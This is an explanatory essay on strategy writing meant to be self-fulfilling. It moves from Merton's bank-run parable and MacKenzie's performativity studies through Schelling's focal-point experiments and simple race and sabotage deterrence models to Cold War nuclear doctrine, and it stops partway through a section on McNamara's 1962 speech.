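# Strategy writing meant to be self-fulfilling, from Schelling's focal points to AGI deterrence proposals

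## What does it mean for a strategy text to make itself true?

Strategy writing is the literature on how states use, threaten and limit force. It includes official doctrine, speeches, academic books and essays by people outside government. Most of it describes a situation or recommends a policy, but some authors also publish where an adversary will read them, hoping the adversary will come to expect what they describe and act on that expectation. A text is self-fulfilling if it helps bring about what it describes because people read and believe it, and self-defeating if being read and believed makes it help prevent what it describes. The longest record of writing meant to be self-fulfilling is the nuclear doctrine of the Cold War. The most recent examples are essays from 2024 and 2025 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people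 do.

### Deterrence and expectation

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or bring them more harm than it is worth. A fortified border deters attackers who expect to be stopped there, and a threat to bomb their cities can deter them even if they expect to get through. Both depend on what the adversary believes, so a weapon the adversary has never heard of deters nobody, and a bluff works as well as a real threat as long as the adversary believes it.

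Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike, so that neither gains by starting a war. It requires submarines, missiles or bombers that would survive an attack, and an essay cannot create them. It also requires each government to believe that the other's surviving weapons would be enough to destroy it and that the other might use them.

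A strategy text can also change what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Two governments may each know that war would ruin them both, yet each may fear that the other doesn't know this and is preparing to attack. A public statement that each knows the other has read can ease that fear by helping to make the danger common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The economist Thomas Schelling used expectations about other people's expectations to explain both commitment and focal points (outcomes that people converge on because each expects the others to expect them).

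### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay every depositor at once, so when enough depositors believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money, the bank fails and the rumour comes true.

Merton pointed out that predictions about people can change what people do, whereas predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. He also gave an example closer to strategy, in which the leaders of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. Merton discussed the opposite case, which he called "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. A published warning of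 a surprise attack would be an example if it led the intended victim to prepare and the attacker to give up.

Merton thought institutions could break such loops where argument alone could not. In the years around the 1929 crash, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year. In the twelve years after the government introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28.

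Merton's parable overstates the power of rumour. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but he found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of the parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because they kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about their finances. A government with an intelligence service is more like a large depositor than a small one, so a strategy text will probably influence it most where the facts are in real doubt.

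Biggs also narrowed the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy by setting two conditions. First, the belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, so that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Second, at least some of the people involved must get the causation backwards, thinking they believed it because it was already true. British drivers keep left because each expects the others to, but nobody misunderstands why, so Biggs counts this as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

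Deterrence could work in either way. Two governments might hold back because both mistook a text for a report of settled fact, in which case anyone who exposed the mistake could undo the arrangement. Or they might hold back knowing that the arrangement rests on what each expects of the other, as drivers do when they keep left, and this knowledge need not weaken it. The term "self-fulfilling text" covers both cases, so it is broader than Biggs's definition.

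### Theories that change what they describe

Performativity is the effect a theory has on what it describes. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied it in financial markets and distinguished four cases that people easily confuse.

The weakest kind is "generic" performativity, which means only that people outside universities use the theory, as when traders consult it or regulators cite it. "Effective" performativity requires that this use change what happens. Use may change nothing, and MacKenzie mentions the argument that the American auctions of radio spectrum used game theory but would have ended much the same without it. If the use makes the world more like the theory, MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who wrote about beliefs that validate themselves. The opposite effect, where use makes the world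 less like the theory, is "counterperformativity".

The same distinctions apply to a doctrine. Officials may quote a strategist in every speech without changing their war plans. The plans may also change without affecting how the adversary behaves. The text has helped to make itself true only if the adversary then behaves more as the strategist described.

MacKenzie did not simply reuse Merton's phrase, partly because "prophecy" suggests a belief, whereas a theory can also be built into software, rules and routines, where it affects even people who doubt it or have never heard of it. A doctrine can likewise be built into budgets, training and target lists. Another reason is that Merton's phrase suggests that any false belief can make itself true. MacKenzie imagines that the inventors of a famous pricing formula had made an algebra mistake and published values double the correct ones. Traders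 who used the formula would have lost money to those who did not, and would soon have abandoned it. Nuclear strategy has no such quick correction, because governments almost never put their largest threats to the test, so a mistaken theory of deterrence could last for decades.

### The Black-Scholes formula

The formula in MacKenzie's example is the Black-Scholes option formula, published in 1973. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, worked out what an option should cost. Their central idea was that a trader can match an option's payoff exactly by holding a mixture of more basic assets and continuously adjusting it. The option must then cost the same as the mixture, or someone could profit from the difference without risk.

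The world's first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how using the formula made the market fit it more closely. The formula gave sellers the confidence to offer options at lower prices. It also made the trade look respectable, and the exchange's lawyer recalled that people stopped using the word "gambling". Regulators let dealers borrow all the money for hedges that stayed close to the ratio the theory prescribed, which made the theory's assumption of unrestricted borrowing more accurate. Traders also used the formula to find and exploit mispriced options. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed and traders applied it, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

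MacKenzie describes the formula's fit at the start as rough. *Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994) measured the fit in later years. The formula needs an estimate of volatility, meaning how widely the share price swings, which nobody can observe directly. Rubinstein therefore compared pairs of options that differed only in their strike price, and calculated the smallest percentage error that the formula had to make on at least one of the two, whatever volatility one assumed. For options on 30 shares in 1976–78, the error was about 2%. For options on the S&P 500 share index, over the widest range of strike prices he compared, it was 0.7% in 1986, 1.6% in 1987, 7.0% in 1988 and 15.3% in 1992. The shares and the index are different markets, so the drop from 2% to 0.7% does not prove that the fit improved. But the index figures all come from one market, and they clearly show that the fit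 worsened after 1987.

In the crash of 19 October 1987, which came in between, the index fell by about 20% in a day. Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the fall in index futures that day had a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. Afterwards traders charged much more for options that would pay out in another crash.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, attributes the move of option prices towards the model mainly to the opening of the Chicago exchange, with the formula playing a supporting role. He compared option prices from the 1870s with modern ones. For a share with a volatility of 30%, he estimated that nineteenth-century prices implied a volatility of 54%, while prices on a modern exchange implied 36%, much closer to the model. The gap narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. But the formula appeared in the same year and helped the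 exchange win acceptance, so the evidence cannot fully separate their effects.

Brisset (2017) goes further in *On Performativity*, arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling, since the crash proved that the financial world had never matched the underlying theory. MacKenzie concedes that the assumption about price movements did not become truer. They disagree largely about what has to come true for a model to count as self-fulfilling. For some years traders set prices much as the formula said they should, while one of its premises remained false. Governments could likewise behave for years as a theory of deterrence predicts, even if the theory is wrong about what they would do in a severe crisis.

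MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the word only for cases in which using a model creates the events that contradict it, so a failed prediction is not enough. The crash qualifies if investors who followed the model's hedging rules sold because prices were falling and so drove them down further, but not if its causes were unrelated to the model. A strategy text would defeat itself in the same way if it persuaded leaders that the balance between them was stable and they took greater risks as a result.

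### What a text does

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances in which the speaker does something instead of reporting something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding enters into a marriage, provided both partners are free to marry and an authorized person conducts the ceremony.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Performativity*, objects that MacKenzie's usage blurs the distinction between constituting something and causing it. The words spoken at a wedding constitute the marriage, whereas using a pricing formula can at most cause prices to change. Strategy texts can do both. When a president announces a guarantee to an ally, the announcement is the guarantee, whether or not anyone trusts it, but any restraint it places on an enemy is a causal effect. A private essayist cannot give guarantees and can hope only to change what governments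 expect.

Austin also distinguished three aspects of an utterance. Suppose a government declares, "If your troops cross the river, we will fire." The locution is what the government says. The illocution is what it does in saying so, which is to threaten. The perlocution is the effect of saying so. The troops may stay where they are, or their commanders may take offence and cross.

Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021), in *Casting the atomic canon*, want scholars to consider all three aspects when they read nuclear strategy. Their essay reviews Lawrence Freedman's standard history, *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, the latest edition of which he wrote with Jeffrey Michaels. They complain that the book, like most of the field, covers what strategists said but neglects what they were doing by saying it. Their remedy comes from the historian Quentin Skinner, who would study Hobbes's *Leviathan*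 as one studies a speech in parliament.

One of their cases is Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War when the atomic bombs fell on Japan. In 1947 and 1948 he wrote that the bombings had been justified and had shocked Japan into surrender. Historians have used these statements as evidence of how the war ended. But Stimson was answering public criticism of the decision, and had his own reputation and his colleagues' to protect. Another case is General Maxwell Taylor, who said two decades after the Cuban missile crisis that he had never heard a colleague express fear of nuclear escalation. Taylor had favoured air strikes during the crisis, and he made the remark soon after nearly a million people had rallied in New York against the arms race.

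Taylor's claim is doubtful mainly because the meeting records and other participants contradict it. A motive does not make a statement false, but knowing what Taylor was doing helps explain why he made the claim and helps a reader decide where to look for other evidence. Egeland and colleagues do not accuse strategists in general of dishonesty.

Egeland and colleagues extend this caution to deterrence itself. Freedman and Michaels hold that the fear of nuclear disaster has made states more careful. Egeland and colleagues accept that it did so in some or even many cases, but say nobody has shown that this benefit outweighs the added hostility and the risk of rapid escalation. They also see little evidence in the Soviet archives that Moscow would have attacked Western Europe without a nuclear deterrent. The absence of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that any text about deterrence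 made itself true.

### Three aims in one text

An author can write about strategy to describe how states behave, to recommend how they should behave, or to bring about a state of affairs by getting readers to believe in it. One text can do all three. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) described a condition in which neither superpower could protect its cities. In the 1960s it also supported the recommendation that governments not build missile defences, because the other side would respond with more weapons. Anyone who hoped that Moscow would accept the same reasoning also had reason to want it widely believed. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The claim that this regime already exists is likewise separate from the claim that governments should build it.

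Biggs noticed a similar mixture in Marxism and in neoclassical economics. Marxists hold that the revolution is inevitable and also that people should work for it. Biggs thinks this combination, though seemingly contradictory, gives a theory much of its power to motivate people, because they find it easier to work for an outcome they believe is coming anyway.

Each aim calls for a different test. A description is judged by whether it was accurate when written, and a recommendation by what would follow if governments adopted it. An attempt to bring something about succeeds only if the intended readers believe the text and therefore change their behaviour in the direction described. The wording seldom shows which test to apply, because an author who wants an adversary to expect restraint has good reason to write "states will hold back" even when "states should hold back" would be more accurate.

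## How can a published text change what two adversaries do?

A government's expectations of its adversary matter whenever its best choice depends on what the adversary does. Schelling analysed two ways of using this dependence. Someone can draw attention to an outcome both sides could settle on, or one side can give up some of its own options so that the other has to adjust.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) began with people who want the same thing but cannot talk to each other, such as a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The wife will go wherever she expects her husband to go, so he gains little by asking where he would go if he were her. To meet, both must think of a focal point, a place so obvious that each feels sure the other has thought of it too.

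He tried similar puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to name heads or tails, with a prize for naming the same side as their partner, 36 of 42 chose heads. Two of them paired at random would have matched about three times in four. When people had to choose a place on a map to meet a partner after parachuting into the area, seven of eight chose the bridge. Of 41 people who had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 made the piles equal. More than half of those who had to meet someone in New York without arranging a place chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

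The answers depend on who is asked. Schelling's sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrived at Grand Central, and people from elsewhere might have chosen another meeting place. A focal point also has to be unique. People given a map with many houses and one crossroads went to the crossroads, but when the map had many crossroads and one house, most chose the house.

A notice can create a focal point where none existed. Schelling imagined two players who win prizes only if they pick the same letter out of five. Neither knows which letters the other prefers, but both can see a sign on the wall with advice to choose R if in doubt and the words "this sign is visible to all players". Nobody enforces the advice, and another letter might suit both players better, but they will still pick R because it is the only letter each can expect the other to pick.

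### Bargaining without talking

In what Schelling called tacit bargaining, adversaries reach an arrangement without discussing it. They usually care a great deal which outcome they settle on, but he argued that a focal point can still decide it if each side would rather accept the other's favourite than reach no agreement.

In one of Schelling's tests, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B players, even though heads offered them the smaller prize. Random pairs from the two groups would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. If everyone had held out for $3, no pair would have matched. In another test, two players each claimed a share of $100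 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that. Thirty-six of 40 players claimed $50.

A puzzle about two army commanders is closer to strategy. Each wants as much territory as possible without a battle, and each must order his troops to a line on the map without knowing the other's orders. Twenty-eight people given the puzzle drew their line along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and 55 of the 56 possible pairings of opposing commanders among them would have led to a clash.

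Schelling could also move a focal point by presenting a problem differently. In one problem, two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them. The incomes didn't change the logic of the problem, but 12 of 16 people divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. He concluded that much of a negotiator's skill goes into formulating the problem before the talks begin. Strategists do something similar when they choose which facts and precedents to put in front of their readers. By the same reasoning, if competing texts stress different facts, no outcome may be obvious.

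Adversaries who can talk may need focal points too. Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to failure. At any point in that range, one side could concede more and still prefer the deal to failure, and the other side knows it. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Likewise, an army that falls back to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there. The argument for stopping at such a place, or at the figure a mediator suggests, is that there is no other obvious place to stop.

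### How much inequality can a focal point survive?

Later researchers repeated Schelling's puzzles with real money and confirmed that people coordinate well when they have no reason to disagree. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment in which people named a year. Many of those who could give any answer named their birth year. When paid for matching a stranger's answer, most named 1990, the year of the experiment. They evidently distinguished their own first thought from what a stranger would expect.

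The results are much weaker when the players want different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Students played anonymously with a random classmate, each choosing X or Y, and earned money only if they chose the same letter. In one version, each got $5 for matching on either letter. In the others, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other slightly more or much more, depending on the version, and matching on Y reversed the amounts.

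Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using an experimental currency worth €0.40 a unit. The table gives the chance that two random players would have matched. If both had chosen by tossing a coin, that chance would be 50%.

| Payoffs to the two players if they match | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
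|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs removed the whole benefit of having an obvious answer. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the patterns behind the American figures. When the difference was ten cents, the players who were paid more for X chose it less often than their partners did, as if each were politely giving way. When the difference was larger, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more. Both patterns led partners to choose different letters.

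The German students played in teams of two, and each wrote a message to persuade a teammate, so van Elten and Penczynski could see how they reasoned. Research assistants classified the messages. In the game with equal payoffs, 48 of the 56 messages that seemed to consider the other team's thinking started from the prominence of X. When the payoffs were unequal, the players stopped looking for an obvious answer and tried to outguess each other. In those three games, only 22 of 275 such messages started from prominence, while 214 started from the assumption that players are drawn to their own higher payoff. One student proposed the option that was worse for the team, because the other team would probably choose its own best option, and hoped the other team was not reasoning in the same roundabout way.

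Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that larger stakes improved coordination only when the payoffs were equal. Their largest payoffs were only three times those in the original experiment, so the result is weak evidence about a crisis in which failure could mean war. Schelling expected focal points to work when the two sides disagree over little compared with what they would both lose by failing to coordinate. But the students failed to coordinate even when they disagreed over only ten cents in five dollars, which is small compared with what they lost by failing.

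Other experiments suggest that the letters X and Y were an especially weak guide. In the version that Isoni and colleagues ran in 2013, two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and discs worth various sums of money. Each privately chose which discs to claim, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything for it. Claiming a nearby disc seemed natural, though the rules gave no advantage to doing so. When two discs had equal value, putting one near each base raised the players' expected earnings from 47% to 84% of the available money. Earnings rose less when the discs differed in value, from 49% to 65% with discs worth £6 and £5, from 46% to 51% with £8 and £3, and hardly changed with £10 and £1.

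Nearness therefore helped despite moderate inequality, whereas a letter had not. People are used to treating what lies on their side as theirs, so the arrangement of the discs probably reminded them of ownership. Strategists who appeal to an existing border or custom are in a better position than those who propose an arbitrary line. Such customs may vary from place to place. In an experiment by Jackson and Xing that the review describes, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards an equal one.

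Some people also hold back when nothing forces them to. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports an experiment with the same grids but a different rule. Players lost only the discs that both had claimed, so claiming everything could never leave a player worse off. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of the 100 participants did so. Most of the others claimed about half the money, and players preferred the discs near their own base. Many of them seem to have asked what the two players should do together, instead of what would pay best for themselves. Governments that distrust each other may be less inclined to think this way than students in a laboratory.

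### When adversaries can talk

Schelling believed that focal points matter even in open negotiations with a deadline. Just before the deadline, each side must make a final choice without hearing the other's reply. If both know which outcome would be obvious at that point, neither has reason to accept anything worse earlier.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this with 312 people. The players saw each other's claims on screen and had 90 seconds to change them and agree. When they could divide the money equally, they usually did, wherever the discs lay. In a game where taking the nearer discs would have given one player £3 and the other £7, none of the 72 pairs divided them that way, and 82% took £5 each.

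The position of the discs mattered more when no equal division of all the money was possible. With two discs worth £6 and £5, 42 of the 72 pairs each took the nearer disc, 28 each took the farther one and 2 failed to agree. With discs worth £8 and £3, only 28 pairs took the nearer discs, 25 took the farther ones and 17 failed to agree. Failures were almost as common in a version where both discs lay midway between the players, so the inequality caused most of the failures. When people can talk, an arbitrary suggestion seems to help mainly in choosing between outcomes that are about equally fair, and to have less influence as the gap between the players' shares grows.

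In an interview with the American Economic Association, Robert Sugden, one of the experimenters, suggested as a historical parallel that the United States and the Soviet Union may have tacitly conceded each other's spheres of influence. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. Fear of a wider war could also have produced this restraint, without any shared idea of spheres.

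An experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993), also in the review by Isoni and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of a published statement. Two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each of which gave 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Without communication, they reached the outcome that favoured a particular player 19% of the time. When that player could send a non-binding message about what he or she would do, they reached it 96% of the time. When there was no message but the other player knew that this player had moved first, without seeing the move, they reached it 62% of the time.

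Words alone can therefore be very effective if only one side sends them and both players would lose by ignoring them. But a government is seldom the only side publishing, and if each side publishes a text naming its own favourite outcome, the two texts cancel out. The message in the experiment was also easy to believe, because a sender who expected the other player to follow it had every reason to do as announced. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the sender.

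### Commitment

A commitment is a step that binds one's own later choice so that others will believe a threat or promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay only $16,000. If he announces that he will pay no more, a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has no reason to believe it, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. If he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, so his announcement becomes true. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller has to accept $16,000 if he would rather do that than lose the sale.

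The buyer won by making one of his own options worse. This required a penalty that was large enough to outweigh the temptation to pay more, that he could not escape, and that the seller knew about. Each of these conditions can fail. For example, the seller might pay the third person to cancel the bet. The seller might also have bound himself first to accept no less than $19,000. If both bind themselves before hearing from the other, there is no sale, even though both would have profited from one.

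Words alone can bind a speaker only in special circumstances. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever says it first wins. Without such a custom, a public declaration works if breaking it would ruin the speaker's reputation, if others would find out, and if the adversary understands this. Breaking a vague declaration would do little damage to that reputation, and breaking a secret one would do none among people who never heard it.

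Governments can bind themselves in several ways. A president can negotiate under a law that only the legislature can change. National representatives can make public statements that stir up opinion at home until any concession would look like appeasement. Schelling noted that democracies and dictatorships may differ in how far public opinion can constrain them. He also warned that a government can bind itself to a position that the other side cannot accept.

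A private author has almost no means of committing a government to a threat. If an essayist announces that the country will retaliate, the government loses nothing by ignoring the announcement, because only the essayist's reputation is at stake. The essay could contribute to a commitment indirectly, by persuading officials to adopt its position or by helping to create a public that would punish its leaders for backing down.

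### A race that both sides would rather avoid

A simple game shows when changing expectations is enough to change behavior. Two governments each decide whether to race to develop a dangerous technology, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is for the government choosing, and the same table applies to its rival's choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
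|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so restraint is the better choice only above that level. A government that puts the chance at 0.6 values restraint at 2.4 and racing at 2.6, so it races. If something raises its estimate to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back.

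Restraint by both governments and racing by both are each self-sustaining, because neither government can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, discusses a game with the same threshold of 2/3 and imagines two islands where people play it every day. On one island everyone expects friendliness and prospers, while on the other everyone expects aggression and stays poor. The people are equally rational and want the same things, but nobody on the poor island can improve matters by becoming friendly alone, so somebody has to change everyone's expectations at once.

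A widely read text might persuade both governments that the other will probably hold back. Both then do, and the text turns out to be right. An essay declaring a race inevitable can cause one in the same way, as the expectation of war does in Merton's example. If the essay lowers the probability each government assigns to the other's restraint from 0.7 to 0.6, two governments that would have held back now race.

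The result depends on how much a government gains by racing alone. If that outcome is worth 3.5 instead of 3, restraint makes sense only if each government puts the chance of the other's restraint at 0.8 or more. If it is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 instead of 4 against a rival that restrains itself and 2 instead of 0 against one that races. No text could then bring about restraint merely by changing what the governments expect of each other. Authors who stress how much the winner of a race would gain may therefore make restraint harder to achieve, even when they argue for it.

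An exception arises if the governments face the same choice every year. Suppose a government that races alone gets 5, but once it has raced, the other will race in every later year. Compared with continued restraint, racing alone then brings 1 more this year and 2 less in every later year. Restraint can last if each government gives every year at least a third as much weight as the year before. Myerson uses the same reasoning to show how threats and promises can become credible in long relationships. The reasoning doesn't apply if the first race settles everything, because the loser cannot respond later.

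### A threat of sabotage

Deterrence can work between two sides in different positions. Suppose one government leads a race and its rival cannot catch up but can sabotage the leader's work. The leader gains 10 if it races unhindered, loses 10 if the rival sabotages it and gets 0 if it holds back. If the leader puts the chance of sabotage at *q*, the expected value of racing is 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 10 − 20*q*. That is 4 when *q* is 0.3, so the leader races, and −2 when *q* is 0.6, so it holds back. At 0.5, racing and holding back are worth the same to the leader.

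Whether the leader should believe the threat depends on the rival's own interests. If the rival would lose 8 by letting the leader win but only 5 by resorting to sabotage, counting the expense and the risk of retaliation, it would choose sabotage. Schelling called a threat of this kind no more than a communication of one's own incentives. A leader that underestimated the danger would eventually learn the truth by suffering the sabotage, but it could learn it in advance from a text that explained the rival's position. The prediction that the leader would hold back becomes true only because the leader believes the threat, which was real all along.

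If the rival would lose 12 by carrying out sabotage, it would rather give in and lose 8. A leader that knows these figures will ignore the threat, however often anyone publishes it. To make the threat credible, the rival would have to commit itself by increasing its loss from giving in by more than 4. It might do this by staking its reputation with allies or its own public, just as the buyer of the house staked $5,000. An essay describing sabotage as certain does not increase that loss.

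The leader will often not know whether the rival would lose 5 or 12 from sabotage. This uncertainty allows both persuasion and bluffing, since a rival in either position would like the leader to believe the lower figure. The rival's claim alone is therefore weak evidence. Arguments that the leader's own experts can check, such as how easily someone could disable a particular facility, should be more persuasive than declarations of resolve.

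Schelling pointed out that a threat of destruction can deter only if the enemy expects to escape destruction by complying, so deterrence also includes a promise. If the leader expected to lose 3 through attacks on its facilities even after holding back, it would race despite a 0.6 chance of sabotage, because the −2 it expects from racing is better than −3. Myerson adds that adversaries must understand a country's deterrent strategy in detail, including what would trigger a response. If the terms are vague, the country will be tempted to deny that a particular case obliges it to act, and its adversaries will know this. In his account, deterrence therefore requires a good deal of coordination with the enemy.

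### What a text needs in order to work

A text that works by coordinating expectations must describe an outcome that would last once people expected it. Myerson similarly argues that social reformers, however persuasive, need a plan that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. There must also be at least one other self-sustaining outcome, because if restraint were the only one, well-informed governments would reach it without the text. The race with a payoff of 3 for the lone racer meets both requirements. The single race with a payoff of 5 fails the first, because each government would gain by abandoning restraint. A treaty or an inspection system might change the payoffs, but the governments would then be responding to it and not just to the text.

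The text must also reach people who make the decision or can influence them. Schelling remarked in 1956 that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is "too weak to enforce his will on those he represents". Suppose each government in the race trusts the other's intentions but sees a 40% chance that someone in the other country will race regardless. Neither can then put the chance of the other country's restraint above 60%, so both race, even if every official in both governments has accepted the argument for restraint.

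Sometimes the decisive audience is a third party. Myerson gives the example of Melos, which Athens destroyed during the Peloponnesian War. Athens ruled most of the Aegean islands, and its hold depended on a reputation for subduing those that resisted. The Melians, who were of Dorian descent, argued that this reputation concerned only islands settled by Ionians, so Athens could spare Melos without losing it. On Myerson's reading, either interpretation could have kept the peace if everyone had shared it. But the Athenians believed that the other islands thought the reputation applied to everyone and would revolt if Melos went free. The Melians' argument was not enough because they could make it only to the Athenians, not to those islands.

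Finally, each side must know that the other has read the text. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because those who attend learn the message and see that everyone else has learned it too. Schelling had made a similar point about leaderless revolts, in which people will act only on a signal that each is sure the others have seen. This is one reason to publish a strategy instead of sending it to each government in confidence.

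Suppose both governments in the race read the same secret study arguing against racing and find it convincing. Each would hold back if it put the chance of the other holding back above 2/3. But neither knows that the other has seen the study, and each still puts that chance at 0.6, so both race. If the study had been public, and each had seen the other discussing it, their estimates might have risen above 2/3.

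The threat of sabotage depends less on such mutual awareness. The leader must learn that sabotage would serve the rival's interests, but the rival would rather lose 5 than 8 whatever the leader has read. If the leader never hears of the threat, the rival carries it out, and both suffer avoidable losses.

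## What did governments gain by publishing nuclear doctrine for Moscow to read?

Paul Nitze, who had headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff under President Truman, distinguished declaratory policy from action policy in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1956. Declaratory policy is what a government says in public about when and how it would use its weapons, while action policy is what it would actually do, given its plans and forces. Nitze wrote that officials make declaratory statements for their political and psychological effects but expect to follow the action policy. He thought the two had grown too different.

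Some gap between published doctrine and actual war plans is unavoidable, because publishing the plans would help the enemy defeat them. Frei (1986), in *Perceived Images*, compared American and Soviet official statements and warned that they were a poor guide to behaviour. The two governments had more room to cooperate in practice than their statements suggested, although he thought the statements also narrowed that room.

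Between 1954 and 1980, American officials made four major statements of nuclear doctrine that they meant Moscow to notice. Each also had readers at home and in allied capitals.

### Massive retaliation, 1954

Nitze's main example was the doctrine of John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State. On 12 January 1954 Dulles told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that the United States would no longer try to match communist armies wherever they chose to attack. It would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, "by means and at places of our choosing". He warned China that if it renewed the war in Korea, the United States might not limit its response to Korea. He was also addressing American taxpayers, since bombers cost less than a large army.

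The plans for a general war were at least as drastic as the speech. A navy captain who attended a briefing at Strategic Air Command that March noted that its bombers could drop 600 to 750 bombs and leave the Soviet Union "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours". The speech was a poor guide to what Eisenhower would do in smaller conflicts. When Vietnamese communist forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu that spring, he did not intervene. He had not gone back on the threat, because Dulles had threatened to retaliate in Indochina only if the Chinese army openly joined the fighting. But the threat evidently did not cover many kinds of attack, and in April Dulles wrote that massive retaliation would not suit every case.

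The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. Other Soviet leaders objected, and in April he returned to the official line that only capitalism would perish. Malenkov may have had Dulles's speech in mind, but the United States had also just tested its most powerful hydrogen bomb, which would have alarmed him anyway. A Soviet leader who publicly accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war gave his rivals at home something to use against him, so anyone writing to persuade Moscow might not be able to tell from its public statements how far the argument had succeeded.

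### McNamara's no-cities speech, 1962

In 1962 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, proposed a way to fight a nuclear war without destroying cities. He outlined it to NATO ministers in secret in May and in public on 16 June, at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. If a major attack on the alliance led to nuclear war, he said, the United States should aim at the enemy's military forces and spare the civilian population. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American ones.

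The idea came from analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, attributes the lasting influence of such ideas more to how scientific and rational they sounded than to their accuracy. McNamara was also speaking to the French, and he called their plan for their own nuclear force dangerous. A small force could threaten little except cities, and if France fired at Soviet cities, the arrangement would collapse.

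McNamara was in effect offering the edge of the city as a focal point, like the river in Schelling's map puzzle.

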